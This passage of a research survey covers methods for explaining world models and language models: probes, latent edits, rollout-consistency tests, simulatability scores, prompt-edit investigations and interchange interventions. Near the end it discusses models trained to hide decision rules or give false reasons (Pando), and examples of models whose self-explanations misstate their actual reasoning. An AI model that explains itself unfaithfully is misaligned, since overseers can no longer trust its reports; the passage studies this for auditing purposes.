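Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, whereas IRIS and DIAMOND are full world models because they predict how a game's screen responds to actions. IRIS turns each image into a four-by-four grid of tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed both models on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, using 10,000 frames per game and the true positions and scores from the console's memory.

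The best linear probes had these $R^2$ scores in Breakout:

| Quantity | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 | −1.21 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.14 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.18 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of learning, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. The ball is more informative, but the pixel probe's negative scores suggest that it overfitted its training frames, so a better-regularised one might have narrowed the gap. In Pong, where the screen is simpler, linear probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

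Most of the information that probes found in IRIS came from its encoder. A probe of the encoder scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the encoder records where things are and the transformer works out how they move. Probes of single frames can't test this because they don't measure motion. In DIAMOND, the information was easiest to read in the narrowest part of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe of the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so the layer still encoded the position, but in a form the linear probe couldn't read.

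Zhang also pushed the activations in the sixth transformer layer of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger pushes caused larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. A push along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of an equal push along the ball's direction.

The test doesn't establish Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations, because it measured how much the output changed and didn't check whether the predicted ball or paddle moved the right way. Pushing activations further in almost any direction should change the output more, and the study didn't test random directions for comparison. The edits to Othello-GPT are much stronger evidence because the researchers compared the network's moves with a specific set of correct ones.

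IRIS also has 40 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which tokens to draw on. The four most selective heads concentrated on different regions of the screen. To see which regions mattered, Zhang replaced the tokens one at a time with zeros, an average or a random token. All three methods gave nearly the same ranking of tokens, and the token covering the score and some of the bricks mattered most. A token's importance correlated moderately with its distance from the ball in Breakout (about 0.56) but hardly at all in Pong (0.13). This difference between two simple two-dimensional games is a reason not to expect the same pattern in other environments.

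### An edit that the model carries forward

An edit to a model's latent state can change one prediction without producing a coherent future. Liu and Chen (2026) tested an edit over 12 predicted steps in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their model tracks two discs that collide in a box, and its latent state has 192 numbers. They wanted to change one disc's velocity by editing the latent state once, with no further observations or corrections during the 12 steps.

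They proceeded as follows:

1. Give the model the same history twice, but change one component of one disc's velocity in the last observation of the second copy.
2. Subtract one latent state from the other, and repeat for 1,024 examples.
3. Find the few directions $U$ that account for most of these differences.
4. Fit a linear formula that turns the physical state and the requested change into an amount $c$ for each direction.
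5. For a new case, add $Uc$ to the latent state and let the model run.

One or two directions weren't enough, but four were. Liu and Chen then fixed the settings and tried the procedure on three newly trained networks, fitting the directions separately for each. A network passed if at least 80% of test cases with collisions, and at least 80% of those without, met every criterion. Two networks passed, with success rates between 87% and 100%. The third failed because it succeeded in only 71% of cases without a collision, although it succeeded in 97% of cases with one.

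As expected, none of the controls produced the requested future: making no edit, making a random edit of the same size, changing the wrong disc, or using an edit meant for another time. The four directions found at step 7 also worked at steps 5 to 9. They worked when the researchers changed both components of a disc's velocity together, although the researchers had fitted the formula only to changes in one component. In the original type of model, these combined edits succeeded in about 90% of cases, compared with 97% when the model received the edited observation directly.

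Edits to position failed. The edited rollouts met the basic accuracy standard, but so did rollouts with no edit or a random one, so the standard was too low to show that the edits had worked. The model may still store positions in a form that another edit could change.

Editing four directions was enough to start the new future, but Liu and Chen don't claim that the model's state is four-dimensional. If the values along those directions were a complete state, the model could compute their next values from them alone. In a linear approximation of the model's dynamics, only about 2–3% of the edit's influence stayed within the four directions after one step, and the rest spread through the other dimensions. The successful edits show where a change can enter the computation, but the model uses much more of its latent state to work out the consequences.

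The model could already produce these futures when given an edited observation, which is an ordinary query. The internal edit therefore revealed something about the mechanism but yielded no new predictions.

### Physics in video models

Four directions were enough in a small model of two discs, but large video models can store a simple quantity much more diffusely. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, using probes trained to tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose sharply to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined, so the information was weaker in the final layer's output.

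In videos of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from about the same depth as the possible–impossible distinction. To see how widely the network spread information about the direction of motion, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the activation direction it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this for about 40–50 rounds before the probes did no better than chance. Someone who removed only the first probe's activation direction and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the information.

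Steering showed the same pattern. Editing the activations along one probe's direction left the motion more than 80 degrees off the intended direction on average, hardly better than the 90 degrees expected by chance. Editing along all the probes' directions brought the average error below 0.5 degrees. Joseph and colleagues decoded the motion from the edited activations, so these results are better evidence about how the network stores direction of motion than about how its predictions use it.

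They also suppressed attention between nearby patches of the video in this part of the network. In the strongest version, the $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at recognising objects in still images barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. The two kinds of physical information therefore depend on some of the same computation, although the network stores them in almost unrelated directions in its activations. A conventional physics simulator would store motion once and reuse it for both tasks.

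*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that probes on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with more complex scenes, did no better than chance at any layer of any model tested. It concludes that the features contain no signal of impossible events, but a probe's failure can't establish that, as the linear probes of Othello-GPT showed. The result does suggest that success on the simpler videos may not carry over to harder ones.

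*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that adding or subtracting a single direction in VideoMAE's activations can make the model treat any video as impossible or possible. The direction came from a probe of the sixth layer that was right about 70% of the time. Adding it raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to about 0.

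However, the experiment used the same probe to choose the direction of the edits and to measure their effect, and moving activations along a probe's direction necessarily changes that probe's reading. Edits in later layers could not have affected the result, because the probe read activations at the sixth layer, before those edits happened. Their lack of effect is therefore not a sign, as Alam takes it to be, that the representation is located in the sixth layer and earlier. A better test would have measured the effect of the edits on a separate prediction later in the network.

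### Perfect probes and corrupted dynamics

A probe of the current state can miss errors in how a model predicts the next one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what they call a "faithful" world model, which here means one that is accurate inside as well as in its answers. Let $s$ be the true state, $a$ an action and $f$ the environment's rule for the next state. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the model's encoder produces, and $\hat{f}$ the model's own dynamics. The definition requires

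$$\hat{f}(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

for every state and action. Predicting forward from an encoded state must give the same result as letting the real environment move and encoding what happens. The encoder must also give different true states different latent states, so that it loses no information. This requirement rules out the constant encoding that JEPA training also has to avoid.

To measure the accuracy of the dynamics, they introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded run and then predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, ending at the latent state $\hat{z}_H$. Encoding the real observations up to the same step gives $z_H$. The score compares the two over many runs:

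$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H,\hat{z}_H).$$

An accurate model scores 100% at every horizon.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use an experiment with no learned world model to show why probes can't replace this measure. A planner had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, and it used the true simulator to predict the effects of its actions. The "latent state" was just the true state. The researchers then added increasing noise to the simulator's predictions, and the LRC and the reward fell together. Both linear and nonlinear probes kept a perfect $R^2$ of 1, because they read only the current state, which still contained the exact positions and speeds, and didn't test the failing function that predicts the next state.

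In another version, the dynamics were exact and the noise was in the encoder. The LRC collapsed because small errors at the start grew along the rollout. The reward could still stay high, perhaps because the planner got a fresh observation before each decision. A low LRC therefore doesn't always mean an agent will fail.

They then tested three kinds of learned world model:

- DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards.
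- TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and future value without reconstructing anything.
- LeWM (LeWorldModel) is a JEPA trained without rewards. A separate planner then uses it to choose actions.

The three tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole) and moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Each model learned from either images or the true state, with four training runs per combination. The researchers measured LRC on 1,000 runs with random actions.

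The table shows some of the results for CartPole.

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

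In the fourth row, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as it did when given the true state, although its 30-step rollouts were nearly useless. Its reward-trained controller may have compensated for the poor dynamics. LeWM had no such controller and couldn't plan the whole swing, even with an LRC of 94.4%. Ranking the two models' rollouts by reward would wrongly put TD-MPC2 ahead of LeWM.

Across the three tasks, rollouts from images got worse faster than rollouts from true states and approached the accuracy of assuming that nothing changes. Probes helped explain why. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values. Position errors were mostly 0–7%, with little difference between images and true states. Velocity errors were 3–22%, and models trained on images did much worse. A single image shows where a pole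 is but not how fast it is moving, and when TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one image at a time, their velocity errors on CartPole rose to about 130%, worse than the control.

Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities along with its usual three images raised its LRC after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8%. LeWM's rose from 96.7% to 99.6%, while DreamerV3's didn't improve. Missing velocities were therefore only part of the problem. In another test, the models received the full true state scrambled by a reversible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. LeWM solved CartPole with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two or three layers.

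Some of the low scores may reflect unfamiliar actions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned mostly from their own behaviour, while half of LeWM's training runs used the same kind of random actions as the test. He et al. found that MuZero's model was also less accurate about actions MuZero would rarely choose. Unfamiliar actions can't be the whole explanation, because the versions trained on true states did much better on the same runs.

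The researchers claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics accurately. That fits the models trained on images, but LeWM trained on the true state of CartPole solved the task and had an almost perfect LRC. The researchers say more carefully elsewhere that their results are counterexamples to the idea that success at a task implies an accurate model.

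### What inspection added and what it missed

Inspection was most useful when it separated causes that querying could not tell apart. A poor rollout from an image might come from a bad encoder or from bad dynamics, and the velocity probes showed that the encoder was partly responsible. The edits to Othello-GPT also tested the network on boards that no query could set up.

Rollouts, which are closer to querying, revealed the errors in the dynamics. If a model decodes its predictions into images or physical quantities, a person could find many of the same errors by comparing those with real outcomes, without seeing a latent state. Probes alone would have missed the corrupted dynamics. Probe results were also reassuring for the taxi networks of Vafa and colleagues, where a probe could usually read the taxi's location although the networks' answers didn't fit one map.

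Researchers also have to name the quantity they are looking for before they can train a supervised probe. A researcher studying Model C might think to probe for the number of presses modulo 3, and would find it. But to probe for progress through the special opening, they would have to know which 20 actions to track, which they don't. Tools that don't need a named target, such as sparse autoencoders, are designed to avoid this problem, but someone still has to work out what the features they find mean.

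## Testing whether an explanation built from queries is faithful

Someone who has queried a model of the three-press lamp might conclude that "the model counts presses modulo 3". This could be a claim about the model's answers, that it will predict "lit" after any multiple of three presses, which new queries can test. It could also be a claim about mechanism, that some set of activations inside the model cycles through three states. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change as the explanation predicts.

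In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg identified the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Models A and B are a counterexample, because they agree on every answer but count to different numbers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, discusses this assumption and adds that language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence even about behaviour.

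### Predicting answers to new queries

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation of one answer passes if it lets a person infer the model's answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too. It said the opposite, so the explanation was misleading about GPT-4 even though it was sensible about Morocco.

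Their main score is precision. Let $C^*$ be the set of new questions that the explanation settles, $h_e(x)$ the answer a person infers from explanation $e$, and $o_x$ the model's real answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x\in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h_e(x)=o_x].$$

A second score, generality, measures how much the questions in $C^*$ differ from one another, because an explanation that covers only near copies of the original question is of little use.

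On yes-or-no factual questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77–84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), so they were little help in identifying which explanations were predictive.

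Precision needs a baseline, however, because someone who knows nothing about the lamp's rule and always guesses "dark" will be right for two-thirds of all press counts. Chen and colleagues scored observers only when they had the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020) had already included a baseline in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by having people predict a model's answers to the same inputs before and after seeing explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this two-phase design with both people and language models as observers.

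Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an observer who would otherwise guess "dark" receives the wrong explanation that the lamp is lit at multiples of six, their accuracy rises from 67% to 83%. This is a normalised simulatability gain (NSG) of 0.5, while the correct rule gives an NSG of 1.

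Mayne and colleagues applied this to explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease. Five models, most of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted the models' answers to 7,000 similar questions. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with an NSG of 11–37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. But 5–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were exchanged.

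The score also applies to an explanation that a person built from queries, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the explanation. However, the choice of observer affects the result. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as observers can bypass the explanation, and describes the test as a measure of usefulness, not of faithfulness to the model's internals. An observer who already knows how similar models behave may do well without reading the explanation, which is another reason to measure accuracy without it.

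### Choosing the test queries

The queries used to build an explanation can't also test it, because a table of the recorded answers would pass that test perfectly. Chen and colleagues point out a related problem with testing an explanation on the input it explains, since the explanation may contain the answer.

New queries can still be uninformative if every plausible explanation predicts the same answers to them. These three explanations of the lamp agree until the third press:

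| Explanation | 0, 1 and 2 presses | 3 presses | 6 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit at multiples of three | lit, dark, dark | lit | lit |
| Lit at multiples of six | lit, dark, dark | dark | lit |
| Lit only before the first press | lit, dark, dark | dark | dark |

Testing three presses distinguishes the first explanation from the other two, and testing six distinguishes the second from the third. The "multiples of six" rule is right for 83% of all press counts but wrong for every odd multiple of three, so a tester could score it at 83% or 0%, depending on which counts they query. Scores are hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which rival explanations the queries could have ruled out.

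Mayne and colleagues describe several ways to choose test questions badly. Changing one feature at a time misses cases in which features matter only in combination. Inserting random words produces inputs that nobody would send. Questions too far from the original test what the model knows about the world more than whether it follows its stated reasoning. For example, a model may say that it judged a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. An observer predicting whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would have to know what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues instead used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

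That solution works better for patient records than for world models. Changing one or two actions in an ordinary sequence would almost never trigger Model C's catch, because the sequence would already need to contain the other actions in the special opening. And a tester who has never thought of a catch has no rival explanation to test against the simple rule.

### CHIVE: finding causes by editing prompts

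In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such explanations in language models. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

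CHIVE works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** It runs the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to count how often the behaviour occurs. This question stays the same for the whole investigation.
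3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate changes. It repeats this 5 to 15 times with different edits.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one investigation, the target model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a computer program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

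Other edits tested rival explanations. If the surrounding program had confused Gemma, showing it the function alone should have helped, but it was still wrong about 93% of the time. Gemma made the error in about 57% of responses when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", and in about 20% when they were named "range" and "offset". Adding a comment that stated what each parameter did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. These results fit the explanation that Gemma relied on what the names suggested. The edits don't show how the names had this effect inside the network.

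Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between.

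The gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that a label is wrong by chance. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can be as high as about 13 percentage points, so noise could easily produce a change of 15 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 50. The gap also makes the test easier than real use, where many edits have moderate effects. The false claims are at least plausible, since each describes an edit the investigator thought worth trying.

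### Whether reading activations improved the predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether inspection tools help someone predict a model's behaviour. An observer model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
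- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation in ordinary words.
- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, each with a short label.

The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B on 1,294 claims. Each number is the chance that the observer rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
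|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two tools clearly made Gemini perform worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did prompts that another model had optimised overnight.

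The observers did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The researchers checked 479 true claims and found only 3 for which any description stated that one caused the other.

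The tools were read-only because the label on each claim is the result of an edit, so an observer who could edit the prompt could run the experiment and get the answer directly. Changing the activations would come close to doing the same. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to predict these behaviours, but the experiment did not test methods that change activations. It is also unclear how much the predictions could have improved, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

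Changing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behaviour in the test, and querying works best for causes of this kind. People want inspection tools mainly for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier questions is still a bad sign for the harder ones. Similar tools have helped uncover behaviours that researchers planted through extra training, possibly because planted behaviours leave obvious traces in the activations.

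### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict their own behaviour. Each model saw one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and answered yes or no. The training sets contained about 37,000 and 40,000 claims.

Both models became much better at judging claims from new investigations, including ones based on a different source of prompts. They came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations. The training also carried over to a task neither model had trained on, saying whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. In the version where the hint was the user's opinion, the smaller model recognised 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with false alarms in 9% of the others. The larger model recognised only 11% but had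 no false alarms, so it had learned something about the hint's influence, though it still nearly always answered "no".

A model that predicts itself well might be using information about its own internals that outsiders lack. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, which gave no sign of special access. Mayne and colleagues had concluded the opposite, because a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither settles the question.

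Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Someone studying a world model would do best to treat such an explanation as another hypothesis to test with queries.

CHIVE was built for language models in conversation, and Karvonen and colleagues did not try it on a world model. The procedure should apply most directly to world models that work in text. A tester could change one action or one detail of the starting state, run the model 30 times, and count how often a predicted event still occurs.

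### One rollout or two shorter ones

An explanation of a world model usually implies that the model has one consistent rule for how situations develop. If so, a prediction ten seconds ahead should match a prediction four seconds ahead followed by another six. Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, turns this into a test. The simulator $G$ takes a state $u$ and a length of time and returns the later state. The error compares the split prediction with the direct one:

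$$E(u;s,t)=\frac{\lVert G(G(u,s),t)-G(u,s+t)\rVert}{\lVert G(u,s+t)\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test needs no correct answers, only two sets of queries.

Shikhman tried the test on two types of network trained to simulate the spread of heat and the flow of a simple fluid, both in one dimension. Larger disagreements were associated with worse long rollouts (rank correlation 0.635 across all runs). Within a single type of network, the correlation could be much weaker. For the fluid, it was 0.16 for one type and 0.41 for the other. The overall figure therefore partly reflects differences between networks and between the two systems, and the test is less good at identifying which rollouts of one network will go wrong. Adding the test to the training objective didn't reliably improve the rollouts.

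A large disagreement is good evidence against any explanation in which the model follows a single rule. A small disagreement is much less informative, because a simulator in which nothing ever changed would produce no disagreement.

The test also assumes that the state passed on at the split contains everything relevant to the future. The lamp's appearance doesn't, because the lamp is dark after one press and after two. Even a perfect model would therefore fail if a tester restarted it from "dark". Passing on the latent state instead makes the test trivial for a model that predicts one step at a time, because stopping halfway doesn't change its computation. For such a model, the test is informative only if the tester turns the halfway prediction into an observation and encodes it again, and that observation is complete enough to predict what follows.

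Developers often avoid the problem by keeping rollouts short. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that some methods limit rollouts to the length over which the model stays accurate, but that researchers rarely report this length as a measure of coherence.

### The same luck in both rollouts

To find out what an action does, a tester can run a model twice with different actions and compare the results. If the model draws random numbers, the two runs may also differ for other reasons. Suppose the lamp's button registers each press with probability 0.7, and a tester compares ten presses with nine presses and a wait. The final counts differ by 0.7 on average, but with fresh random draws the difference has a standard deviation of about 2, so a single comparison shows almost nothing about the effect of the extra press. If both runs use the same draws at the same steps, the counts differ by one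 or not at all.

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose this for video world models. The model generates a rollout and stores every random number it uses. It then goes back to a chosen step $t^*$ and continues with different actions and the same random numbers. Any difference between the two videos should be confined to things that the changed action could have affected. A real simulator, run with both sets of actions, shows which parts of each frame these are. If $D_t$ marks those parts of frame $t$, the violation is

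$$L=\sum_{t>t^*} d\big(x'_t\odot(1-D_t),\;x_t\odot(1-D_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the frames from the two rollouts, $d$ measures how much they differ, and $\odot(1-D_t)$ blanks out the parts that the action could have changed. If a car brakes and a tree on the horizon changes shape, the tree counts towards $L$.

One pair of rollouts could refute the explanation that "braking affects only the cars behind." The score becomes useless when the action moves the camera, because every pixel may then legitimately change. The tester also needs to control the model's random numbers, which outsiders can rarely do.

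As with a fixed random seed, the comparison shows how this network pairs random numbers with outcomes, not how a real event would have gone. That limit matters less for explaining the model, because the pairing is a fact about the network even if it is an arbitrary description of the world.

Reusing random numbers is an old technique for comparing simulations, but using it to test video world models is still a proposal. Ma and colleagues illustrate it in a small grid world and leave larger experiments for later. Shikhman's test has more evidence, though only from two simple systems.

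### The same procedure on an untrained model

Another useful comparison is to apply the whole procedure to a network with the same design but random weights. Researchers already do this with probes, as in the studies of Othello-GPT and IRIS, but doing it with explanations built from queries is a suggestion rather than an established method. A high score can simply mean that the answers were easy to predict. For example, an untrained network might answer "dark" whatever the person does, and the explanation "the lamp never lights" would then predict its answers perfectly. If someone can find an account of objects and forces in the untrained network's answers that is as detailed and convincing as the one for the trained network, the account of the trained network probably comes more from the person than from the model.

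### Swapping activations

None of these checks can establish that an explanation describes the mechanism. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test that claim with interchange interventions, which move activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Write the explanation as a small causal model that names the intermediate quantities and says how each depends on the others.
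2. Propose where in the network each quantity is stored.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at that place.
4. Run the network on another input, the base, but swap in the recorded activations.
5. Check that the output matches what the causal model gives when the same quantity takes its value from the source.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers. According to the explanation, the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the result at a place $L_1$, and then adds $z$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6). After the swap, $L_1$ should hold $4+5=9$, so the output should be $9+3=12$.

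This pair of inputs can't distinguish the first explanation from a rival in which the network adds $y$ and $z$ first and stores that sum at $L_1$. Under the rival explanation, the swap puts $5+6=11$ there, and the output is also $1+11=12$. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the first explanation still predicts 12, but the rival predicts 15.

To meet the full condition, the prediction must hold for every pair of inputs. If it does for every intermediate quantity, the explanation is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model whose parts behave like parts of the network. Three numbers from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, or a million pairs to test for each place in the network. On larger tasks, researchers can test only a sample, and they could miss a rare exception as easily as they would with random querying.

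Real networks rarely match an explanation perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures partial agreement using interchange intervention accuracy, essentially the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. It also describes how to swap a quantity spread over many neurons by first translating the activations into other coordinates. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to produce the predicted outputs under such swaps, so that they come to fit a causal model chosen in advance.

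Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known algorithm gave the correct labels by working through matching phrases. A network based on the language model BERT labelled 88.5% of new pairs correctly, and an older kind of network labelled 46.3% correctly. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's structure, but they found no such structure in the older network. The swap result for the BERT network is informative because that network could have reached the same accuracy in some other way.

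A successful swap is stronger evidence than a successful probe, since a probe can read information that the network never uses. But a successful swap doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, two different algorithms passed every swap test.

### Both tests on "the model counts presses modulo 3"

As a claim about answers, the explanation is correct for both Model A and Model B. An observer who knows the rule predicts every answer correctly, so the NSG is 1 for any choice of queries.

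The explanation needs more detail before anyone can test it as a claim about mechanism. Suppose each model has one neuron per state, only the current state's neuron is active, and each press activates the next neuron in the cycle. Model A has three neurons and Model B has six. Someone who watched either model during runs of up to two presses would see neurons 0, 1 and 2 activate in turn. They might propose that these neurons hold the number of presses modulo 3.

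To test this, they take a run with five presses as the source and a run with one press as the base. They copy the values of the three neurons from the source into the base, then press once more. According to the explanation, the neurons now hold a remainder of 2, so the next press should light the lamp.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Active neuron in the base, after one press | 1 | 1 |
| Active neuron in the source, after five presses | 2 | 5 |
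| Active neuron in the base after the swap | 2 | none |
| Prediction after one more press | lit | dark |

Model A passes and Model B fails. After five presses, Model B's count is in neuron 5, which the swap left out. The swap therefore left all of Model B's neurons inactive, which never normally happens, so its answer of "dark" is weak evidence by itself. But the failure shows that the three neurons don't hold the whole count, and looking at the others reveals the six states.

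Swapping all the neurons would not have exposed the difference between A and B. Once a model of this kind has its entire state from the source run, it continues exactly as the source run would have, so the swap gives the same result as an ordinary query of five presses followed by one more. A and B agree on every query. To learn more than queries can reveal, the tester has to swap only part of the state or look at the activations directly.

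Model B also passes the test for a looser claim, that the model's state determines the remainder, with neurons 0 and 3 both standing for a remainder of 0. Every swap of the full state then gives the predicted answer. Read this way, "The model counts presses modulo 3" is true of Model B but incomplete, because it leaves out that the model stores each remainder in two different ways.

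## Querying and inspection compared on models with known hidden behaviour

To compare querying with inspection directly, researchers train a rule or habit into a model, give investigators different tools, and score what each investigator recovers. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the behaviour. They call such a model a model organism, after the biological term for a species, such as the fruit fly, studied as a stand-in for others.

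Pando and AuditBench, two large comparisons of this kind from 2026, use language models, not models of an environment. Their results apply only partly to world models, because several of the best query tools work by asking a model to describe itself. A model that outputs only images, or only "lit" and "dark", can't do that.

### Pando: ten answers and one tool

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input has ten named fields. In one of three scenarios, the fields describe a car (its brand, price, horsepower and so on), and the decision is whether to buy it. Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree, a series of checks on one to four of the fields. A two-field rule might approve new cars only if they cost less than $50,000 and used cars only if they cost more.

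If a model states its rule when asked, an investigator with an inspection tool may find the rule by asking, and the success will be credited to the tool. Zhong and colleagues therefore controlled how the models explained their decisions. They trained a third of the models to give decisions without reasons, a third to give decisions with the real reasons, and a third to give decisions with reasons from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one.

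Every investigator saw the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the model's decisions on them. Most also received one kind of extra information about those ten cases. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The score was the share of the model's decisions on those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

The extra information came from tools such as these:

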